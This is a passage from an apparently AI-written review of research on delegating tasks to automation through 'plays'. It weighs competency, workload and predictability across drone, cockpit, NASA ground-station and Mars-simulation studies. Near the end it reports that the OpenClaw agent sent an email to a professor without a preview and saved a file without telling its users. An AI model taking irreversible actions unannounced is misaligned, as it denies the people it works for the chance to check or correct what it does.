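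These problems need different remedies, but all could produce the same poor score. An experimenter could separate some of them by telling half the operators as soon as a play stops fitting the situation. If those operators do as well as people who have always steered by hand, their manual skills are intact and their difficulty is in noticing that the play no longer fits. If they are still slower, they are probably out of practice. The experimenter should also record when each operator first notices the problem, because a late correction can come from late noticing or slow steering.

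Fern and colleagues list the work by Miller's group among the studies in which plays improved performance and workload. An improvement on average can still conceal a loss in the situations that no play fits. Suppose that plays raise the success rate by *g* percentage points where they fit and lower it by *l* points where they do not. If a fraction *f* of situations are ill-fitting, the average gain is

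(1 − f)g − fl,

which is positive only if f is less than g/(g + l). In Fern's experiment, people correctly marked about 8 percentage points more of the civilian vehicles with plays than in manual mode. If an ill-fitting play lowered the figure by 24 points, a number invented for this example, plays would help on average as long as fewer than a quarter of situations were ill-fitting.

The loss depends on how soon the operator notices that a play fits poorly. If she can return to manual control and abandons the play after ten seconds, she loses little more than those ten seconds. If she can foresee what the play will do, she can avoid calling it. In the triangle, a more competent system is also less predictable. But when a play fits poorly, unpredictability makes the human and machine together less competent, because it keeps the operator from rejecting the play.

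None of Fern's three plays was designed for following a moving military vehicle, so in every mode participants had to point a camera at the vehicle and press a button that kept the camera on it. They followed 59 per cent of these vehicles on average, with no significant difference between the modes. Having plays for other jobs therefore did not make people noticeably worse at this one. However, they practised it in every mission and knew from the start that they would have to do it themselves. An operator who has relied on plays for months and then finds that none of them works could do much worse.

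Fern and colleagues caution that plays helped in their experiment because each one matched a job that came up repeatedly. They expect a small set of plays to be less useful where tasks change often, and think operators there must be able to modify plays easily. But modifying a play takes work, and the operator will be doing it in an unfamiliar situation. Plays are therefore likely to reduce workload least in the situations that designers anticipated least.

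A designer could also respond by writing many more plays. This would leave fewer situations uncovered, but the operator would have to learn and choose among more plays, and two plays with similar names might behave differently.

### More choice and more vehicles

Drone operators liked FLEX-IT, the Air Force interface with several control modes, but their ratings and comments cannot show whether they would complete more missions with it. Gloria Calhoun, one of the FLEX-IT researchers, favoured adaptable automation in a 2022 review.

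However, letting operators adjust a system does not always improve their performance. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues studied how much information automation should give about its workings. People used the automation more accurately when it was more transparent, but those who could choose the level of transparency were no more accurate than those with a fixed level.

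Judging by Tatasciore and colleagues' experiment, a designer of plays could use a well-chosen fixed display instead of letting each operator decide how much of a plan to see. The fixed display could work just as well and would spare the operator a decision. But the experiment was about choosing information, so the result may not hold for choosing what the drones do.

A field trial that ZME Science describes involved far more vehicles than the simulator experiments. Two trained commanders took turns running mock military missions, in shifts totaling one and a half to three hours a day. The largest mission had 110 drones, 30 ground vehicles and up to 50 additional vehicles. The commander assigned tasks to the vehicles, moved around a virtual model of the area and dealt with thousands of hazards, which the researchers marked with simplified QR codes. Some hazards moved, and some required several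 robots to work together.

A commander with well over a hundred vehicles cannot steer each one or check every route, so she must leave most choices to software. The trial shows that a trained person can run such a mission, but it included only two commanders, so it cannot establish how often others would succeed. A commander can also supervise a swarm without being able to predict what each vehicle will do, provided that enough of them reach the right places.

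### Has anyone tested play detail step by step?

None of these experiments varied a play's level of detail in steps while measuring competency, workload and unpredictability together. The third RoboFlag experiment came closest, because its interfaces differed in how broad a task people could delegate, and a broader task leaves more choices to the robots. Its results cover people's performance and workload, but do not show whether the broader tasks led to more surprises.

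Fern's experiment could have tested the delegation of a single step, choosing the drones, because participants who called a play could either name the drones or let the software pick from those under their control. Fern and colleagues did not compare the two. The road-patrol play would also have been useful for studying predictability. The software calculated each flight path from the drones' current positions, so the same call could produce a different path each time. Participants could have drawn the path they expected before the drones flew it.

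In the Air Force research, people did worse when related jobs had different levels of automation. Ruff and Calhoun think people lost track of which level was active. The finding is indirect evidence about unpredictability, because performance alone cannot show what people expected the software to do.

A proper test would also have to control who chooses the level of detail. If operators choose, they will probably give short orders when they are busy and longer ones when they have time. Short orders would then coincide with difficult moments and could seem to cause poor performance that was due to the difficulty. Assigning the level of detail at random would solve this. For a road patrol, one group might give only the name of the play, another might also name the drones, and a third might name the drones and specify the path.

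However, random assignment removes the freedom that Miller and Parasuraman consider the main advantage of delegation. A second experiment would therefore have to compare operators who must use a fixed level of detail with operators who can choose it. The first experiment would measure how much work each additional instruction adds and how much uncertainty it removes, and the second would show whether operators know when an instruction is worth giving. Some missions in both experiments should include a blocked road or a lost drone, so that the play does not always fit.

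The Air Force already has software that could support such work. Hughes and colleagues describe Fusion, a framework for studying how people interact with flexible automation. Its operator interface has built-in measuring instruments. The Air Force's IMPACT control station is one version of Fusion.

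## What did flight-deck and ground-station studies find?

Pilots who tried plays in a simulated single-pilot cockpit liked them and were willing to give the software most of their tasks. In a NASA ground station, operators reported less workload when the software explained its advice and took over part of the checklist, but they spent longer on each decision. Most of this evidence is opinion, and very little of it concerns how well people could predict the software.

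### Why flying alone is a hard test

International rules for passenger flights call for two pilots (Harris, 2022, *Single-pilot airline operations*). Researchers are studying two ways to manage with fewer (Tokadlı, 2021, *Toward Human–Autonomy Teaming in Single-Pilot Operations*). In reduced-crew operations, one pilot flies alone while the other rests outside the cockpit and returns if the workload gets too high. In single-pilot operations, only one pilot is on board.

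The second pilot is most useful when something goes wrong. In *Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)*, Shively, Lachter and colleagues give the example of a captain who has the first officer fly the aircraft and talk to air traffic control, so that the captain can run a checklist and work on a new destination. Pilots also check each other's actions. One says what she is about to do, such as turn right, the other confirms it is correct, and both watch the result.

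In Miller and Parasuraman's terms, a little effort spent talking makes the crew members more predictable to each other. A few words are enough because airlines train all their pilots in the same standard procedures, so two people who have never met can fly together. These procedures serve much the same purpose as Miller's backplane. Software that replaces the first officer must take on some of her tasks and also be as quick for the captain to understand as she is.

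*Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I* (Mosier, Fischer and colleagues, 2017) describes two emergencies that show how much work a crew may face. In 2010, an engine of Qantas Flight 32 broke apart after take-off from Singapore and damaged many of the aircraft's systems. For more than 90 minutes, the crew dealt with a long series of alerts, which often directed them to repeat actions they had already taken. Meanwhile, a fuel leak was unbalancing the aircraft further. The crew eventually set the alerts aside, worked out what still functioned, and landed safely.

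In 2007, an engine on American Airlines Flight 1400 caught fire as the plane climbed out of St. Louis. The crew interrupted the engine-fire checklist several times, for instance to tell the flight attendants they were turning back. US investigators found that the delay in steps such as cutting off fuel to the burning engine contributed to the failure of other systems.

A lone pilot in either emergency would have had little time to give detailed instructions or review a plan, and an unexpected action by the software could have been disastrous. Workload and unpredictability are therefore most harmful at the same time, which makes it hard to accept more of one to reduce the other.

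### Help from the ground

A person on the ground could take over some of the missing pilot's work. NASA explored this in six experiments, which Battiste, Lachter and colleagues summarise in *Human-Automation Teaming*. In the first, ten two-pilot crews flew both side by side and from separate locations. When apart, they seemed less sure who had control of the aircraft and whether the other pilot had already entered an altitude, which crews in a shared cockpit can settle with a nod.

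NASA then gave 18 crews a display that showed who was responsible for what. With the display, the crews talked for longer and shared more information relevant to their decisions. When a captain asked for help, however, the ground operator concentrated on that aircraft and stopped routing other flights around storms. Battiste and colleagues concluded that anyone helping with an emergency should first hand over their other aircraft, as airline dispatchers already tend to do.

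But one ground operator for every aircraft would save an airline little money. NASA's third experiment, with 35 airline pilots, therefore compared two ways of helping a flight in an emergency: either the operator who had been following the flight stayed with it, or a specialist took it over with only a brief message. Performance did not differ. Battiste and colleagues infer that good displays can quickly give a newcomer the information she needs.

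The fourth experiment added software that monitored a whole fleet for bad weather, route deviations and mechanical faults, and a planner that recommended airports for diversions. The ten participants found these tools useful, but one was not always sure whether the planner was prioritising weather, distance or time, and so relied more on personal judgement. Operators who do not understand a recommendation may end up doing the planning themselves, in which case the automation saves them little work.

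### A Playbook co-pilot

Tokadlı, Dorneich and Matessa (2021) tested plays with 20 pilots in a simulated single-pilot cockpit. The software acted as co-pilot and shared tasks, responsibility and authority with the pilot. The pilot could call a play through a Playbook interface and modify it during the flight, which also changed how tasks were divided between pilot and software. The pilots preferred the Playbook interface for working with the software.

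Tokadlı and Dorneich, in *Comparison and synthesis of two aerospace case studies to develop human-autonomy teaming* (2023), report that the pilots wanted to give the software as many tasks as possible and saw themselves as supervisors who would monitor both it and the flight. Because they could delegate so much, they did not think their workload would be much higher than with a human co-pilot.

This is encouraging for delegation, but impressions of workload and efficiency can mislead, as they did in Findlater and McGrenere's menu experiment. A pilot who has handed over most of her tasks must still notice when the software gets one wrong, and she may not appreciate how hard that is until it happens.

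The tradeoff implies that pilots who delegate this much will find the software harder to predict. They used the Playbook interface to see what the software was doing and why, so they apparently needed to keep track of it. They also wanted it to take part in decisions more like a human would, and they still preferred human co-pilots after the experiment. In interviews, experienced pilots said they can assume a certain standard of judgement in a colleague because they know how she was trained. They expected the software's judgement to be harder to assess, at least at first.

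Single-pilot flying also shows that delegation cannot depend entirely on the operator. In a two-pilot crew, each pilot can see whether the other needs medical attention. Tokadlı and Dorneich argue that a single-pilot cockpit should detect when the pilot is incapacitated or performing badly, and that the division of tasks should then change. An unconscious pilot cannot call a play, so the software has to take over by itself. The pilot could authorise this before the flight, much as crews of the Army's Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate authorised some functions before a mission.

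In the single-pilot work, Tokadlı and her colleagues developed 33 requirements for software that acts as a teammate, covering coordination, the allocation of tasks and authority, displays, training and regulation. They drew on published literature, interviews with four pilots, and models of how cockpit tasks and decisions would change without a second pilot. The simulator study then helped to check the requirements. The list is useful to designers, but a requirement that pilots consider sensible may still fail to make flights safer.

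### An assistant on a simulated Mars station

Tokadlı and Dorneich's second case study concerned space crews too far from Earth to rely on Mission Control in an emergency. A message from Mars, for example, can take 20 minutes to arrive. Forty-four people worked on a simulated Mars station with a software assistant. In one version, the assistant reported its actions only in a single panel, using text and sound. The other version added graphical markers of the assistant's actions throughout the interface.

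Participants resolved problems faster with the single panel when workload was low, but faster with the version that marked the assistant's actions when workload was high. They said the marks let them see what the assistant was doing and why without having to stop and work it out.

This supports the idea that unpredictability can itself create workload, at least for a busy operator. However, the experiment measured how long people took, and their explanation of the difference is only indirect evidence of how well they could foresee the assistant's actions.

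### NASA's diversion plays

*A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task* (Brandt, Lachter and colleagues, 2017) reports NASA's most direct use of plays for airline operations. Four airline dispatchers (median experience 11 years) and two airline pilots (each with more than 10,000 flying hours) each followed up to 30 aircraft from a simulated ground station. Researchers acted as the pilots on board and created emergencies such as an open cargo door or a critically ill passenger.

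The operator learned of a problem from an alert or a radio call. If the aircraft needed to divert, she called one of 13 plays, such as "Medical Emergency". This started NASA's planner, which ranked airports by factors such as risk, fuel, distance, arrival time and medical facilities. Each play had its own preset weights for these factors. A checklist also appeared, with the operator's steps in white and the software's in blue. Once she and the pilot had agreed on an airport, she sent the new route to the aircraft, and the pilot would ask air traffic control to approve it.

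A table showed how each airport did on each factor. In one medical emergency, the planner recommended Cheyenne over Denver. Denver was closer to the aircraft, but Cheyenne's airport was only three nautical miles from a trauma centre. An operator who thought landing soon mattered more could move a slider to change the weights and ask for a new ranking.

An invented calculation shows what a slider can do. Suppose that the planner scores each airport out of 10 on two factors and adds the weighted scores. Cheyenne gets 9 for medical care and 6 for arrival time, while Denver gets 6 and 8. If *w* is the weight on medical care and 1 − *w* the weight on arrival time, then

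Cheyenne = 9w + 6(1 − w), and Denver = 6w + 8(1 − w).

The planner ranks Cheyenne first whenever w is greater than 0.4. Lowering w from 0.9 to 0.5 wouldn't change the destination, but lowering it from 0.5 to 0.3 would change it to Denver. In Miller's terms, the weights are a policy. The operator can't easily tell from the slider which airport the planner will choose, but she can run it again to find out before she sends anything.

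### Less reported workload, but slower decisions

After about three and a half hours of training, each participant worked through two 50-minute scenarios, with about six diversions in each. Participants had the full set of tools in one scenario. In the other, they had a paper checklist, could not change the weights, and did not see the table of factors. The order varied between participants.

At the end, participants compared the two versions on a scale from 1, for the version without the tools, to 9, for the version with them. The average was 8.33 for reducing the workload that the task required. This measures how strongly participants preferred the tools for reducing workload, not how much their workload fell. A slide summary gives the figure as a score of 8.33 out of 9 for reduced workload, which could be misread as a large drop. If everyone answered in whole numbers, the average and the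 reported spread imply that three people chose 9, two chose 8 and one chose 7.

Strybel, Keeler and colleagues, in *Measuring the Effectiveness of Human Autonomy Teaming* (2017), studied the same six people's behaviour. They asked for workload ratings from 1 to 5 at regular intervals, timed changes of flight plan, and used cameras to record where people looked. Workload ratings were lower with the tools, but people took about 60 per cent longer over each change of flight plan:

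| Measure | With the tools | Without the tools |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the diversions they chose, out of 9 | 7.83 | 6.33 |
| Confidence in the planner's recommendations, out of 9 | 6.67 | 5.33 (not significant) |
| Planner's recommendations were acceptable, out of 9 | 6.67 | 5.33 (not significant) |
| Would rely on the planner without hesitation, out of 9 | 5.67 | 5.17 (not significant) |
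| Time for each change of flight plan | 101 seconds | 64 seconds |
| Time looking at the planner | 54 seconds | 28 seconds |
| Time looking at the traffic map | 38 seconds | 21 seconds (not significant) |
| Time looking at other displays | 10 seconds | 16 seconds (not significant) |

The extra time may matter in an emergency. A jet flying at 450 knots covers nearly five nautical miles in 37 seconds. Six diversions would take the ground operator about ten minutes of a 50-minute scenario with the tools and a little over six without them. The operator can spare the extra four minutes if the emergencies come one at a time, but perhaps not if two happen at once.

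Some of the additional time went on reading and some on adjusting the weights. When people left the sliders alone, they still looked at the planner for 42 seconds, compared with 28 without the tools, although this difference was not statistically significant with so few participants. Strybel and colleagues ask whether the extra time led to better decisions, but their results do not show whether it did. If it did, the operators gave up speed for competency. Otherwise, the tools made the job feel easier but take longer, without improving decisions.

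The ratings showed lower workload with the tools. Battiste and colleagues later wrote that the eye-gaze data did too, but those data are harder to interpret. People spent a smaller share of their time looking at other displays, which could mean they needed less information from them. But they also spent almost twice as long looking at the planner, and reviewing the automation's advice is part of the work of delegating.

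The slider records suggest that at least one play did not quite fit its emergency. For a lavatory fire, five of the six operators changed the weight that the play gave to distance, presumably because they wanted the burning aircraft to land closer than the planner first suggested. Only two operators made any adjustment for bad weather at the destination, and only one each for a wheel-well fire and a medical emergency. The sliders let operators correct the play without abandoning it, but this took some extra work. If most operators make the same correction, the designer could change the preset weight so that they do not need to make it.

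### The same tools in the cockpit

In its sixth experiment, NASA put the planner, alerts and plays on a tablet in a simulated cockpit. Twelve airline pilots each flew three 15-minute emergencies with the tools and three without them. Battiste and colleagues found no difference in the pilots' ratings of workload, situation awareness or trust, but the pilots significantly preferred having the tools. Cover, Reichlen and colleagues also report in *Analysis of Airline Pilots Subjective Feedback to Human Autonomy Teaming* that the pilots favoured the tools and procedures.

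The abstract of Battiste and colleagues' paper is more favourable, stating that pilots reported a lower workload with the tools. Both statements can be true if pilots said this when asked directly but gave individual flights the same workload ratings with and without the tools. That possibility is a good reason not to treat the ground operators' 8.33 as a measurement of workload.

The tools may also suit a ground station better than a cockpit. A dispatcher with 30 aircraft has to quickly understand one she was hardly thinking about a minute ago, while a pilot has only her own aircraft to understand and the tablet gives her more to look at as she flies.

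### What the comparison can show about plays

Strybel and colleagues list plays among the features of both versions tested in the ground-station experiment. The versions differed in the automated checklist, the explanations and the adjustable weights, so the results cannot show whether calling a play is better than starting the planner in some other way.

They do concern part of delegation, because the electronic checklist gave some steps to the software. Participants liked it, rating it 8.67 out of 9, though one wanted to keep the paper version as well. But the experiment introduced it together with the explanations and weights, so nobody can tell which of the three reduced the reported workload or slowed the decisions. The two accounts of the experiment also disagree about how much explanation people had. Brandt and colleagues say the traffic map gave reasons for the recommended airport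 in both versions, whereas Strybel and colleagues say it did so only in the version with the new tools.

With six participants, chance could explain some of the results. Brandt and colleagues compared several ratings and found a significant difference in only one, people's confidence in the diversions they chose. Participants could also easily tell which version had the new features, and the laboratory that developed those features was asking for their opinion. Brandt and colleagues describe the experiment as an initial study meant mainly to demonstrate the tools and collect suggestions.

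Only one question came close to measuring predictability. Participants rated how closely the planner's recommendations generally matched what they would have recommended themselves. The average rating was 5.83 out of 9, and four of the six participants agreed that the recommendations matched their own. But agreeing with a recommendation is different from predicting it. A dispatcher who knows that the planner always favours large airports may predict its choice and still disagree every time. Participants also answered this question only once, at the end, so their answers cannot show whether the tools made the planner more predictable.

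With a small change to the procedure, the researchers could have directly measured how well operators predicted the planner's top choice. After calling a play, each operator could have named the airport she expected the planner to rank first, and the researchers could have counted how often she was right. To isolate the effect of plays, they could have given two groups the same explanations, checklist and sliders, then had one group call a play with preset weights and the other set all the weights by hand.

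### How NASA used the 2007 paper

The NASA researchers took the idea of plays from Miller and Parasuraman but did not test their tradeoff. Brandt and colleagues cite the 2007 paper for the Playbook approach, which they used to set goals and divide roles between operator and software. Battiste and colleagues cite it for the same purpose and for its warning that adaptive systems take the authority to delegate away from people. They intend to keep that warning in mind as they make their own software more adaptive.

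The NASA paper *Developing a General Framework for Human Autonomy Teaming* (Lachter, Brandt and Shively, 2017) discusses a different tradeoff, between normal operation and failure. Automation improves performance and workload while it works, but people often recover less well when it fails. This can happen even when the automation is predictable. For example, a pilot may know exactly what her autopilot will do and still be out of practice at flying manually when it disconnects.

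The NASA design also limits delegation more than Miller's does. Battiste and colleagues want people to be able to delegate tasks through plays, but insist that only a human can execute the final action. The planner therefore has what Miller calls "recommend" authority over the choice of airport. Its suggestions can surprise the operator, but it cannot divert an aircraft by itself. The drawback is that she has to review its suggestions. The longer decision times are consistent with this, although she had to approve the route in both versions.

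Brandt and colleagues planned to replace the simple checklists in later versions with plays that have branches and varying levels of automation. Such plays could handle more situations, but operators would have more to remember about what each one might do. Participants were not ready to let the planner choose airports by itself, and one thought it still needed work before people could trust it.

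### NASA's 2025 research agenda

*Challenges, Research, and Opportunities for Human–Machine Teaming in Aviation* (Graydon, Holbrook and colleagues, 2025) reviews regulations, standards and recent NASA research to identify what evidence aviation still needs. It calls for research on how well human-machine teams perform as a whole, what happens when people and machines divide the work in new ways, and whether people in these teams can still cope with unforeseen dangers. It also calls for methods of assuring that machine-learning components are correct and harmless, and for a better understanding of what makes communication between people and machines clear, timely and accurate.

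Plays also need to be studied under unforeseen dangers. NASA wrote its 13 plays for the events in its own scripts, so the ground operators always had a play to call. An airline would have to know what happens when no play exists for an event, or when damage to the aircraft makes the usual play unsuitable, as might well have happened on the Qantas flight.

How to divide the work also remains an open question. In Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett calls for team autonomy to safeguard global airspace*, Pritchett argues that designers should explicitly coordinate the roles of people and machines instead of just dividing the functions between them. A two-colour checklist shows who does each step, but it may not show that a delay in one of the operator's steps is holding up the software, or that the software's last action has changed what the operator should do next.

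This research needs larger samples and scenarios that other laboratories can repeat. Strybel and colleagues suggested a shared aviation testbed with easily changed scenarios. Aerospace America reports that NASA has since developed the Human-Autonomy Teaming Task Battery and plans to share it with other researchers. The battery is meant for studying people who supervise growing numbers of uncrewed aircraft, so research on airline cockpits may still need its own testbed.

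## Can a design escape the tradeoff?

A better design can probably improve competency, workload or unpredictability without making the other two worse. Training and well-made displays look like the most promising ways to do this, but both take some of the operator's time, and nobody seems to have measured all three quantities with and without them. There is less evidence for two other proposals, which are to design around the ways people and machines depend on each other and to make the automation more capable.

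### Moving along the tradeoff and improving it

Designers improve the tradeoff when they make at least one of the three quantities better without making another worse, which economists call a Pareto improvement. If another gets worse, they are moving along the tradeoff instead.

Some invented figures illustrate the difference. Suppose a supervisor's drones complete 80 per cent of their missions, each mission takes ten minutes of her attention, and she correctly predicts the drone's route 60 per cent of the time. A designer then tries four separate changes:

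| Change | Missions completed | Attention per mission | Routes predicted | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software stops asking for approval | 80% | 6 minutes | 45% | Moves along the tradeoff |
| Quicker way of entering targets | 80% | 8 minutes | 60% | Improves it |
| Map shows the planned route | 80% | 10 minutes | 85% | Improves it |
| Software may re-route around storms | 90% | 9 minutes | 50% | Moves along the tradeoff |

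The last change may well be worth making, since two of the figures get better, but the supervisor gives up some predictability for it.

Whether a design seems to escape the tradeoff can also depend on which work the researcher counts. The ten minutes per mission don't include any time the supervisor spent learning to read the map, even if that took two days of lessons, or the work of a colleague who has to keep the map up to date. An apparent improvement can therefore be a move along the tradeoff, with the extra work done earlier or by someone else.

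### Training and rehearsal

An operator who has rehearsed a play, as a football team does, already knows more about what the automation will do, so a short order leaves her less uncertain. Rehearsal also moves effort from busy periods to quiet ones, the reverse of what Wiener called clumsy automation.

Suppose rehearsing a play takes 30 minutes and saves the operator 20 seconds of reading each time she calls it. She recovers the 30 minutes after 90 calls. That takes about three months if she calls the play once a day, but she may never reach 90 calls if she needs it only in a rare emergency. The rehearsal may still be worthwhile, because 20 seconds matter far more during an engine fire than during training.

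No experiment seems to have compared rehearsed plays with unrehearsed ones. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) studied the related question of whether people use automation more carefully after seeing it fail. In the second of two experiments, 88 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When a fault occurred, software proposed a diagnosis and a repair, and carried out the repair if the student agreed. Students could check the diagnosis against readings such as tank levels and gas flows. They had all practised with the software, and their instructors had warned them that it could be wrong.

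For half the students, the first diagnosis of the session was wrong. Everyone then received 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one. Of the 44 students who had not seen an earlier failure, 9 accepted the final wrong diagnosis, compared with 2 of the 44 who had. The number of correct diagnoses made no significant difference.

In the longer sessions, students who had seen an early failure checked 97 per cent of the readings they needed, and the others checked 92 per cent. This looks like an improvement in the tradeoff, because the more careful students and the software made fewer mistakes together, and the checking did not take significantly longer. But Manzey and colleagues did not ask these students to rate their workload or to predict when the software would be wrong.

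The results suggest that operators should experience a failure in training, since a warning alone had less effect. Students' trust in the software largely recovered after about 20 correct diagnoses, but they kept checking. But the session lasted about two hours, so the experiment cannot show whether an operator would still be checking a year later.

People trained to check more will still miss some mistakes. Of the 11 students who accepted the final wrong diagnosis, five had opened every reading needed to recognize that it was wrong. Four of these five could not correctly recall what the readings showed. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking but not seeing". An operator who opens a drone's plan and approves it can make the same mistake.

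For plays, the equivalent of an early failure would be a rehearsal in which the play does not fit the situation, such as using the road-patrol play to watch a parked truck. An operator who rehearsed only plays that worked would learn how each play normally runs but would not practice noticing when to abandon it.

Training can also go out of date. If an update changes the planner's behavior, an experienced operator may confidently expect the old route and be more surprised than a beginner who had no expectation. She then has to relearn how the planner chooses routes, so frequent updates reduce the benefit of rehearsal.

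A defender of the tradeoff can reply that training is itself work, so the operator has only moved her workload earlier. This is a good reply if she calls the play twice a year, but a much weaker one if she calls it every day for ten years, because the half-hour of rehearsal becomes negligible over that many uses.

### Displays of the automation's plan and reasons

A display can tell the operator what the automation is about to do and why. Researchers call this transparency. Reading the display takes effort, but so does sorting out a surprise. Suppose that the display takes *d* seconds to read, a surprise costs *c* seconds, and the display lowers the chance of a surprise by *q*. The operator saves time overall if

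qc > d.

If the display takes 5 seconds to read and a surprise takes two minutes to sort out, the display saves time when it prevents more than one surprise per 24 readings. It then reduces both workload and unpredictability. If surprises are rarer or quicker to sort out, the operator spends more time reading than she saves, and only predictability improves.

Researchers have long recommended transparency. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, cite their own 2024 literature review, in which transparency and how control is transferred were the two most consistent subjects of advice over three decades. They add that researchers have more recently warned about the workload transparency adds. Operators must scan each additional panel, and the effort may outweigh the benefit when they are busy.

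Their own study, for the US Army, tested both features on 24 Army aviators with an average of about 2,590 flying hours. Like Bailey's students, the aviators did several cockpit-like jobs at once: putting out warning lights, answering radio calls, keeping a drifting circle on a target and balancing two fuel tanks. The automation could take over any of these jobs but did them imperfectly, scoring about 80 per cent on most of them. Software estimated the aviator's workload from the jobs in progress. When the estimate rose too high, it picked the job whose automation would reduce the workload most.

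In half the sessions, the software switched the automation on and off by itself. In the other half, it only suggested a change by colouring a switch red or green, and the aviator decided. The experimenters also varied the display. In some sessions, a panel showed the estimated workload and the thresholds at which the software would act, and let the aviator adjust its decisions to some extent. In the others, they hid the panel. Each aviator worked through all four combinations for ten minutes each:

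| Average result | Panel hidden, software decides | Panel hidden, aviator decides | Panel shown, software decides | Panel shown, aviator decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload rated afterwards, out of 100 | 61 | 62 | 62 | 60 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Warning-light score | 64 | 67 | 68 | 67 |
| Radio score | 48 | 62 | 41 | 77 |
| Understanding of the situation, out of 1 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
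| Anticipating what comes next, out of 1 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |

Vogl and colleagues conclude that showing the panel increased workload and made aviators worse at anticipating events. They recommend hiding such information by default and showing it only on request or in training. But most of their own figures suggest the opposite. The aviators' workload ratings hardly differed between the displays. Only two workload measures differed significantly, multitasking efficiency and the warning-light score, and both were better on average with the panel. Vogl and colleagues reversed the sign of both measures so that a higher number would mean more workload, and the table above restores the original signs.

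The scores for anticipation also contradict the conclusion, since they averaged 0.63 with the panel and about 0.29 without it. The scores for understanding do support hiding the panel. They averaged 0.78 without it and 0.70 with it. Unless the published averages are wrong, the study supports showing the panel more than it supports hiding it.

Even the anticipation scores don't directly measure how predictable the automation was. The experimenters obtained them by freezing the simulation and asking about future events, which is close to the ideal method for measuring unpredictability. But their example question was how many seconds remained until the next request for a workload rating. An aviator could answer that correctly without knowing which job the software would take over next.

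The example question about understanding was which jobs had been automated during the previous round. Aviators understood the situation much better when they made the switching decisions themselves, perhaps partly because people remember their own decisions more easily than a machine's.

Letting the aviators decide may have improved the tradeoff more clearly than the panel did. The aviators scored better on the radio task and did not report significantly more workload, whereas Bailey's students found asking for help tiring. This may be because the Army software suggested when to switch and the aviators did not have to renew the decision every ten seconds. They could also leave the radio to the automation as long as they liked, which may explain their higher scores.

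Other studies suggest that the form of a display matters a great deal. NASA's ground operators took longer to decide when they had a table of reasons, whereas small marks on the simulated Mars station's screens helped busy people work faster. An operator can read a mark at a glance while doing something else, but she has to stop to study a table. Designers are therefore more likely to improve the tradeoff if they show the automation's next action where the operator is already looking and give the longer explanation only when she asks.

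### Designing for interdependence

Some researchers think it is a mistake to start a design by asking how much of a job to give the machine. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, propose "coactive design", in which designers start from what people and machines need from each other while they work. They argue that levels of automation hide these needs.

One of their objections is that the levels do not form a single scale. A machine that lists the options makes much of the decision if it leaves out some that the person has no other way to learn of, even though it seems to have less power than a machine that chooses among them. They also point out that almost any machine is fully autonomous if its task is small enough, as a car that cannot deal with traffic is when it only has to follow an empty road.

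Levels also leave out helpful behaviour that a task does not require. For example, a colleague might mention that she is running late or that it has started to rain. The others could finish the job without knowing this, but it helps them plan. Johnson and colleagues call this "soft interdependence" and say they have observed that it separates great teams from good ones.

A designer who follows their method lists each step of the work, then writes down what each party depends on the other for. Applied to the play "Overfly target", the list might look like this:

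| Step | What the operator needs from the software | What the software needs from the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Choose an aircraft | Which aircraft are free, and why it prefers one of them | Whether she is saving an aircraft for another mission |
| Plan the route | The route, and how old the weather report is | Dangers that are missing from its records |
| Fly to the target | Early warning of a delay or a change of route | News that the target or the deadline has changed |
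| Take the picture | Whether the picture is usable | What the picture is for |

The designer can use the list to work out which messages the interface must carry in each direction. For example, the software needs a way to learn about a missile battery that only the operator knows of. A designer using a scale of levels would not see this need, only that the software chooses the route and the operator approves it.

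Johnson and colleagues criticize levels of automation, which Miller also found too coarse. Their approach does not refute Miller and Parasuraman's claim, and they do not say it does. One of their examples illustrates the tradeoff. In this example, a computer that used to list options and wait for the person to ask it to choose now chooses without waiting. The person has one fewer request to make, but she no longer sees the options and has lost a chance to steer the choice. In Miller and Parasuraman's terms, the change reduces her workload and makes the computer less predictable.

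Coactive design is better understood as a way to find improvements. A message such as "ten minutes late because of wind" takes two seconds to read and may spare the operator several minutes of wondering where the drone is. Information from the operator can also raise competency for similarly little effort. If she marks the missile battery on a shared map, every later plan can avoid it, and she doesn't have to rule out the same routes each time she calls a play.

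The drawback is that messages accumulate. A supervisor of ten drones that each send a helpful remark every minute would receive one every six seconds on average. The designer still has to decide which messages are worth interrupting her for, and can't do that from the list of dependencies alone. Johnson and colleagues support their case with argument and examples, but do not report an experiment comparing a system designed their way with one designed by levels.

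### More capable automation

A more capable machine may need fewer instructions because it can work out the details, but it can also do more things that its user does not expect. In Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), *Assistant or Actor?*, 20 computer science students each gave five everyday tasks to OpenClaw, an AI agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. On average, the students rated its success at 4.3 or more out of 5 on four of the tasks and 3.7 on the other, an email to a professor that the agent wrote and sent without showing it to them first. Their wish that it had asked before acting averaged 4.65 for the email, far higher than for any other task. All 20 objected to the missing preview, including one who acknowledged having told the agent to send the email.

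The students also rated how well they understood what the agent would do before it acted, a rough measure of predictability. Average ratings ranged from 3.2 for the email task to 4.0 for finding a date in a folder, but they did not differ significantly across the five tasks. The email task may therefore have stood out because a surprise would be more serious, since nobody can take back an email that a professor has read. Even a harmless surprise bothered some of the 20 students, 8 of whom remarked that the agent had saved a schedule as a file without telling them. However, everyone did the tasks in the same order, and the experiment did not include a less capable agent or a version with a preview, so it cannot show whether greater capability improves the tradeoff or only strikes a different balance within it.

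Pochampally and colleagues recommend previews for actions that the user cannot undo or that other people will see, and standing rules such as always asking before sending an email but never before searching files. Miller's scheme already allowed different authority for different parts of a play. Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge that previews would slow the agent down, and that users may give up on rules that are too complicated. Two 2025 studies they describe also suggest that review is unreliable. In one, He and colleagues found that people easily misjudge agents whose plans look plausible but contain subtle errors. In the other, Virk and Liu found that business users often missed serious flaws in AI analyses, even after being warned that AI makes mistakes. If a more capable agent's errors are harder to spot, the effort its user saves on instructions may go into checking its work.

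### Does more automation make failures worse?

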